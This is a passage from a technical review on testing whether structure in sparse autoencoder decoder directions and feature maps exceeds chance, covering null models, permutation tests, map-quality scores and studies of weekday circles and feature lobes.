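The chain of chance neighbours is a good example. For five features chosen in advance, the mean of the ten pairwise cosines in a random dictionary has a standard deviation of 0.0442/√10, or 0.014. A mean of 0.06 would look like strong evidence for such a group, because it is more than four standard deviations above zero and has a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000. But 4,096 features form almost 10¹⁶ groups of five, so a random dictionary contains something like a hundred billion groups with a mean that high, and the map draws the viewer's attention to some of them.

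A researcher can get a valid p-value for a group by comparing it only with groups found in the same way on null maps, rather than with five features drawn at random. But the researcher may have looked at many groups and reported the best, and the p-value doesn't correct for that. Among 1,200 chance groups, about 60 would pass a 5% threshold.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of groups inspected. For 40 groups, the threshold becomes 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and reaching a p-value that low takes at least 799 null dictionaries. The count must include every group the researcher considered, even briefly, on every version of the map, a number that researchers rarely remember in practice.

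I would expect most researchers to find it easier to compare maxima.

The test applies the same grouping procedure to each null dictionary and records only the largest gap. If the real group's gap is larger than all 19 of these gaps, p = 0.05, regardless of how many groups there were to choose from.

A second SAE, trained on the same model with another seed, gives a fresh test of a group that someone chose on the first. The test is partly circular if the researcher matches each feature to the closest decoder direction in the second SAE, because the matching itself can make the group pass. If each counterpart has a cosine of 0.95 with its original and the errors are unrelated, the counterparts of two features with a cosine of 0.5 will have an expected cosine of 0.95² × 0.5, or about 0.45.

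Matching features by the texts that activate them avoids this. Even then, requiring all five features to match is too strict. If SAEs share only 30% of their features, as in the Llama 3 8B comparison described earlier, and matches are independent, all five would have a counterpart about 0.2% of the time. A better test is to write down the group's theme, find every feature in the second SAE that responds to it, and measure the gap of that new group. Success would show that the family doesn't depend on one training run, but it could still result from a tendency of SAE training that both runs share.

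### Shuffling the labels

If the features were labeled before anyone saw the map, a permutation test can show whether features with the same label are closer together than other features. The analyst computes the mean cosine among features with a given label, then randomly reassigns the labels many times, keeping the number of features per label fixed, and counts how often the shuffled mean is at least as high as the original. The formula for p is the same as before, with shuffles in place of null dictionaries.

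The test should shuffle features rather than treat each pair as a separate observation, because each feature belongs to many pairs. Xia and colleagues faced this problem when they compared distances between three types of bone marrow cell in the original 38-dimensional space. One comparison, between sets of 119,888 and 22,302 distances, gave a t statistic of −13.1. That would be overwhelming evidence if the distances were independent, but the p-value was 0.049 when the comparison was tested against 1,000 random reassignments of the cells.

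A label test can also succeed when the features form no visible group on a map. For example, seven features for days of the week form 21 pairs. In the running example, the mean of 21 random cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a mean of 0.04 would give a very small p-value. But 0.04 is far below 0.16, the cosine with a typical chance neighbour, so it would not lead UMAP to put the seven together. The test shows that the features tend slightly to point the same way, which is a much weaker claim than that they form a cluster.

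Automatic labels bring their own difficulties, because neighbouring features can get similar labels for reasons unrelated to the meaning of their directions:

- Two features may fire on the same few documents, in which case the labelling model sees nearly the same texts twice. Near-duplicates are the extreme case.
- Features that fire very often tend to invite vague labels. If they also share a component, they will be close together and have the same vague label.
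- Some labelling prompts may include the output tokens that a feature promotes. Those depend on the decoder direction itself, so similar directions would produce similar labels almost by construction.

Labelling features from separate sets of texts deals with the first problem. Shuffling labels only among features that fire about equally often deals with the second, and leaving out the output tokens deals with the last.

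Wrong labels can also distort the result of a permutation test. Yan and colleagues name the quality of automatic explanations as a key limitation of their concept-search tool. Searching for "fox" consistently brought up features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour, which they present as a semantic relationship that persists across layers. If both features were labelled as animals, the pair would count as a success in a permutation test, even though the "fox" feature is about Fox News.

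### Scoring every point on the map

Biologists have the same problem with maps of cells and have built tools that score each point. For each cell, Johnson and colleagues' EMBEDR computes t-SNE-style affinities in the original space and on the map, then measures their mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It does the same for null data. A cell's p-value is the share of null cells that the map represents at least as well.

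EMBEDR generates its null data in the same way as the column shuffle, except that it draws values with replacement. Johnson and colleagues generated the null data after preprocessing, which for most of their datasets ended with a reduction to 50 principal components. This null is therefore similar to the principal-axis shuffle and stricter than a shuffle of the raw gene measurements. They point out that maps of the null data can still show clusters.

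The main example was a set of 4,771 mouse bone marrow cells. At default settings, neither t-SNE nor UMAP represented most cells' neighbourhoods well compared with the null. At a t-SNE perplexity of 1,000, more than half the cells did far better than the null, but no single setting suited all of them. With about 150 neighbours, over 80% of the macrophages were placed better than noise, but with about 1,200 none were. The more numerous B cells and granulocytes needed about 1,200 neighbours and broke into spurious clusters with about 150. A dictionary with families of very different sizes could well behave the same way.

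Xia and colleagues' scDEED compares wider neighbourhoods. For each cell, it lists the nearest half of all other cells, once by distance in the original space and once by distance on the map. It then takes the map distances to the cells in each list, in order, and correlates the two series. It labels a cell trustworthy if this correlation falls in the top 5% of a null distribution from column-shuffled data, and dubious if it falls in the bottom 5%.

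On the Hydra map, with 24,985 cells and a perplexity of 40, scDEED marked 4.77% of cells as dubious. These included one of two separate clusters that contained the same type of neuron and had hardly distinguishable gene activity. Raising the perplexity to 230 joined the two clusters and cut the dubious share to 0.51%.

EMBEDR classified most cells on the original Hydra map as dubious. Xia and colleagues call this result unreasonable because it would make the published map meaningless, but such a test should determine whether the map is meaningful. Their other criticism is stronger. EMBEDR relies on t-SNE's own loss, which tends to fall as perplexity rises, so it tends to select the highest perplexity available.

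Much of the disagreement probably comes from the methods' different labeling rules. EMBEDR treats a cell as noise unless it scores better than the null, whereas scDEED calls it dubious only if it scores worse than nearly all of the null. scDEED gives no label to a cell that looks like shuffled data. On a UMAP map of mouse lung cells, it labeled 3.14% of cells dubious and 50.71% trustworthy, leaving 46% that it could not distinguish from shuffled data. A low share of dubious cells therefore does not mean that the rest are trustworthy.

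Liu and colleagues take a different approach and need no null data. They hold the finished map fixed, change one point's original vector slightly, and work out where the point would now go. On a reliable part of the map, a small change should produce a small move. They found two kinds of jump, one that exaggerates the separation between clusters and one that creates spurious local structure, and they give a score for each. If f(x) is the place on the map for a vector x, the perturbation score is the largest value of

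|f(xᵢ + e) − f(xᵢ)|

over a few shifts e of a chosen length. It picks out points that the map has put firmly in one cluster although they could almost as easily have landed in another. The singularity score is 1 divided by the smallest curvature of the loss around the point's position. When the loss is nearly flat in some direction, even a tiny change can send the point a long way.

All three methods would need some care with decoder directions. By default, scDEED compares each feature's nearest half of the data. With 4,096 features, that is about 2,048 neighbours, most of them with cosines indistinguishable from chance. A family of five accounts for only four of those neighbours, so the score would depend little on whether the map had drawn the family correctly. EMBEDR and the perturbation score use closer neighbours and seem better suited. But t-SNE affinities do not change when every cosine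 shifts by the same amount, and scDEED uses only the order of the original distances. A good score based on either is a reason to trust a point's position on the map, but testing whether its group is closer than chance still requires the cosines themselves.

The three papers tested their methods on single-cell data, images and simulations, and none of them tried an SAE dictionary.

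## What structure in decoder directions survives comparison with chance?

Decoder directions are more structured than random directions. Features that fire in the same documents tend to point in similar directions, some small families of features are in a meaningful order that would almost never arise by chance, and the directions are concentrated far more in some dimensions than in others. Continua are harder to establish, because the angles between decoder directions don't reliably show which features cover the same curved shape.

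### Large groups

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether related features lie near each other, which UMAP maps had only suggested. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They grouped features into "lobes" based only on when the features fire, so the decoder directions did not influence the grouping.

They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block. For every pair of features they then computed the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

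φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ n₀ m₁ m₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, n₀₀ is the number in which neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers in which only one does. The first feature fires in n₁ blocks and is silent in n₀, and m₁ and m₀ are the same counts for the second. A clustering algorithm used these values to sort the features into lobes. With two lobes, the features in one fired mostly on code and mathematics, and those in the other fired mostly on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

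Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the lobes correspond to regions of the original space:

- They clustered the features again, this time by cosine similarity, and measured how much one grouping reveals about the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that of randomly shuffled labels.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on features it had not seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of the same classifier on random directions.

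These figures show that the link is real, but they don't measure its strength, because they grow with the number of features. With two equal lobes and 16,384 features, the mutual information between shuffled groupings would have a standard deviation of about 0.00004, so 954 standard deviations would be about 0.04, compared with 0.69 for a perfect match. The two groupings would agree on roughly 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal lobes, 954 standard deviations would be about 16% of the maximum.

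An uneven spread of directions can't explain the result by itself, because shuffling the labels leaves every direction in place. However, neither test checks for gaps. A dictionary that formed one continuous cloud, with code features towards one end and prose features towards the other, would pass both. The evidence therefore supports broad regions with different functions, but not separate clusters.

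Li and colleagues also coloured a t-SNE map by lobe, and the lobes look localised on it. The map only illustrates the claim, since both tests use the original vectors.

The same link appears between individual neighbours. Pairs of features with high cosine similarity had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, although the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12. Kendiukhov found almost no such link in the gene models with the blank maps, so SAE training doesn't always produce it.

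### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues compared the overall spread of the directions with an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which is equally wide in every dimension. In layer 12, the variance along the i-th principal axis fell roughly as i^(−0.47) over the first 100 axes, so the first axis had nearly nine times the variance of the hundredth. The exponents were −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24, for ratios of about three. For 16,384 uniform random directions in 2,304 dimensions, random-matrix theory gives a ratio of about 1.1.

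The decline was much slower for the model's activations than for the decoder directions, so the activations' unevenness is unlikely to be the full explanation. Li and colleagues leave the cause open.

A cloud can be uneven without containing clusters. To test for clusters, Li and colleagues compared the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. This is the right kind of null. They conclude that the directions are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers.

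That conclusion is hard to rely on. The paper defines its measure as the Gaussian's entropy minus the cloud's entropy, so higher values should mean more clustering, yet it cites lower values in the middle layers as agreeing with strong clustering there. It also calculates the Gaussian's entropy with an exact formula but estimates the real cloud's entropy from nearest-neighbour distances in 100 dimensions, where such estimates can be far off. Applying the same estimator to random draws from the matched Gaussian would be a fairer test.

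Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms, a small-scale structure in which the step from "man" to "woman" would equal the step from "king" to "queen". They clustered the differences between decoder directions and found mostly noise. When they removed dimensions unrelated to meaning, such as one that tracked word length, parallelograms became clearer in the model's activations. But this result concerns activations, not decoder directions, and they chose the dimensions to keep by how well those dimensions separated known types of word pair, which favours tight clusters of those types.

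### Small groups

The best-studied small families are the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found all three in GPT-2 without using UMAP or t-SNE. Their method has three steps:

1. Group the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the model's activations using only the features in one group, and skip tokens on which none of them fire.
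3. Plot these reconstructions along pairs of principal components.

For all three families, the points formed a circle in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues then scored all 1,000 groups by how poorly simpler features could explain their two-dimensional patterns. A pattern scores low if it splits into two independent features, or if many of its points lie in a narrow band, as happens when two features never fire together. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. With another way of combining the two criteria, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th.

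This control compares the circles with other groups from the same SAE, so it shows that they are unusual among real groups, but not how often similar patterns would appear in a random dictionary. The calendar order helps in judging the role of chance. If seven unrelated directions each fired on a different day, the reconstructions would still form seven clumps, but their order around the centre would be arbitrary. Ignoring rotations and mirror images, seven points have 6!/2 = 360 possible orders. Engels and colleagues examined up to four planes per group, so the probability of at least one showing the right order by chance is at most 1 in 90, which is weak evidence after a search through 1,000 groups. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so even with four planes the probability is about 1 in 5 million.

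The circles consist of reconstructed activations, which depend on how strongly each feature fires as well as on its direction. They don't show that the decoder directions themselves form a ring. If the circle's centre is away from the origin, the directions share a component, and two directions at an angle θ around the circle have a cosine of

(h² + r² cos θ) / (h² + r²)

where r is the radius and h is the distance from the origin to the circle's centre, measured at a right angle to its plane. If h is twice r, the cosines between seven evenly spaced day features range from 0.62 to 0.92. Every member is then close to every other, and the family could easily look like a compact clump on a map. Engels and colleagues did find such a shared component. It corresponds to the intensity of the representation, and they describe the full shape as a cone.

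Interventions provide the strongest evidence that the weekday circle belongs to the model. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation to another day's position on the circle. They then subtracted the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a possible next word) from the original answer's and averaged the differences, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher on average. In layer 8, the plane found by clustering decoder directions gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to activations from these problems. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the first gave −2.32 and the second about 0.03.

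A circle does not always help a model solve such problems. GPT-2 also has a circle for weekdays, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

### How features can cover a curve

A continuum is a curved line or surface in activation space, which an SAE has to approximate with straight directions. Suppose the activations form a circle around the origin and only one feature may fire at a time. With m evenly spaced directions, every point is within 180/m degrees of one of them, so the largest squared error is sin²(180°/m) of the squared radius. That is 15% with 8 directions and 1.7% with 24. If two features may fire together, the SAE can reconstruct every point exactly as a positive combination of the two directions on either side of it, and adding more directions doesn't reduce the error further.

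Bhalla and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, tested this on synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, spirals and Möbius strips. Each shape was placed in a random orientation in 128 dimensions, and every data point was the sum of points from a few of the shapes. The team trained SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could fire at once. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's less technical account of the study, describes the three ways features covered a shape. The last column of the table gives the likely consequence for a feature map.

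| Regime | How features cover the shape | Likely appearance on a map |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Each feature responds to its own small part | A band or ring if adjacent parts have close directions, with gaps if the tiles are coarse |
| Compact capture | A few shared features act as coordinates for the whole shape | Possibly scattered, since the directions can be at right angles |
| Dilution | Many features respond to overlapping parts of different sizes | A partial or uneven group |

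Bhalla and colleagues measured compact capture by how well a few features could reconstruct each shape. Capture was best when about four features could fire at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fragmented coverage mentioned earlier was a case of dilution. One feature fired at the cold end of the temperature curve and another at the hot end, but no small set of features described the whole curve.

A band on a map can reflect a continuous structure in the activations even if the band has gaps. If eight features tile a circle around the origin, adjacent directions are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71, while the next nearest are at right angles. Each feature has only two close neighbours, so the map may show gaps between features even though the activations form an unbroken circle. A larger dictionary trained on the same model might fill the gaps.

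The features may also not follow the curve at all. In most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some of the features for calendar years fire on a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, while others fire on a particular decade. There is no reason to expect a map of such features to run in order from 1900 to 1999.

Bhalla and colleagues warn that similar directions may not be enough to find a shape. Their evidence is a comparison of five similarity measures on the three features that best explained each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate the three groups. The clearest results came from how often one feature fires when another does, and from an Ising model, which estimates direct links between features after accounting for how often each one fires. The Ising model also detects features that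 tend not to fire together, such as those that cover different parts of a shape.

The test covered only nine features, and cosine similarity does not always fail, since Engels and colleagues used it to find weekday features in other models.

### When the gaps are in the model

A recent study of the weekday circle suggests that gaps can also come from the model itself. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's activations towards the previous or next day, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" also caused shifts about as large as those from the phrases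 about time.

Gupta and colleagues also moved activations halfway towards a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving activations the same distance outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved activations around the circle at a steady pace in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

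Natural text did not fill the gaps between weekdays either. Gupta and colleagues took about 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six to subtract the effect of the preceding text. The activations then formed seven separate clusters. A map that shows weekdays as seven separate groups would therefore represent the model accurately, even though the groups form a circle. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as colour.

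### Must a map without hidden structure look random?

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel argues more broadly from feature maps that superposition cannot fully explain feature geometry. Suppose we had a perfect list of features and knew exactly when each one fires. If superposition were a complete explanation, he reasons, the model could put the feature directions anywhere as long as they were nearly perpendicular, so a UMAP map of them "should be a random mess". He points out that real maps contain enough structure to explore for hours.

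The argument assumes that we know what random directions look like on a UMAP map. Their appearance depends on the method and its settings. For example, t-SNE can produce clumps from pure noise at low perplexity. How long a map holds someone's attention also doesn't measure how much the dictionary differs from a random one. Part of the interest comes from the labels, and a frozen random decoder can have sensible labels too. A map of random directions made with the same settings would test the assumption, but the post doesn't include one.

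Decoder directions can also have non-random structure that is consistent with the superposition hypothesis. Mendel allows for a more sophisticated version of the hypothesis, in which correlations between features determine the important structure. Under that version, features that often fire together might well have closer directions, so a clustered map would not be surprising. A comparison with a null model of independent directions can refute only the simpler version.

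Mendel's conclusion has better support from evidence that doesn't involve a map. The lobes show that direction and function are related, and the months are in calendar order. Templeton and colleagues' cosine rankings around the Golden Gate Bridge feature also support the conclusion. Together these findings make it very unlikely that directions are placed arbitrarily.

The circular order of the days of the week does not rule out an explanation based on correlations. Mendel considers the order especially telling because high cosine similarity among all seven days would not produce it. But Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in training data can produce circular arrangements, so the order could follow from which days tend to appear in similar contexts.

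The interventions show that Mistral 7B uses the circle, but they don't show that a circle is better than another arrangement, because moving an activation would disrupt any arrangement that later layers had learned to use. A circle has one clear advantage for calendar arithmetic, because adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day. With seven arbitrary directions, the model would need to learn the answer for each starting day separately.

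### What the SAE contributes

Even when a family of directions is far closer together than chance predicts, some of its structure can still come from the SAE, often through feature splitting. The narrow features that replace a broad one can share a large component, which may well come from the model. But the number of narrow features depends on the size of the dictionary, as shown by Bricken and colleagues' base64 family, which grows with the dictionary. The number of points in a group is therefore a poor measure of how finely the model divides a concept.

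Mendel also suggests why the groups themselves might not be units the model computes with. In a space where distance matches difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about boats, so clusters would form because of what people write about. If SAE training works somewhat like clustering, it could turn these clusters into features even if the model computes with something else.

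Decoder directions can be close together without splitting if they share components. Levinson describes earlier work in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, broke an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". If such a feature is an equal mix of three perpendicular parts, its cosine is 2/3 with a similar feature that shares two of them and 1/3 with one that shares only "scientist". In 1,280 dimensions, even 1/3 is about 12 standard deviations above chance. A cluster of scientist features could therefore form because many of them include the "scientist" part.

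In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to reduce such mixing during training. The main SAE had 20,480 features on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, and a second SAE with 1,800 features learned to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions. The training loss penalized the main SAE for every direction that the second SAE could reconstruct easily.

At the best setting, the average absolute phi coefficient between features fell by 7.5% and a score for how well descriptions fit the features rose by 7.6%, but the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Some mixed features split. For example, a single feature for the word "too" became one for "too hot" and another for "me too".

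The drop in co-firing may be smaller than it looks. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had an average of 0.00227, but four others averaged 0.00215, and the penalised SAE's value of about 0.0021 is only about 2% below that. The study measured co-firing and descriptions instead of cosines, so it doesn't show how much closer or farther apart the directions became.

With the strongest penalty, reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20% and co-firing increased instead of falling. Levinson attributes this to the penalty pushing apart directions that share real structure in the data. Varying the penalty could also help test groups in feature maps. If a group disappears under a mild penalty with little loss of accuracy, it probably came from the particular directions the SAE learned. A group that persists, or that breaks up only with a large loss of accuracy, is more likely to come from the data and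 the model.

A more direct test is to look for the same structure in the model's activations without using an SAE. The weekday circle passes this test. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each day and found the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full activation space. The route followed calendar order in every case they checked.
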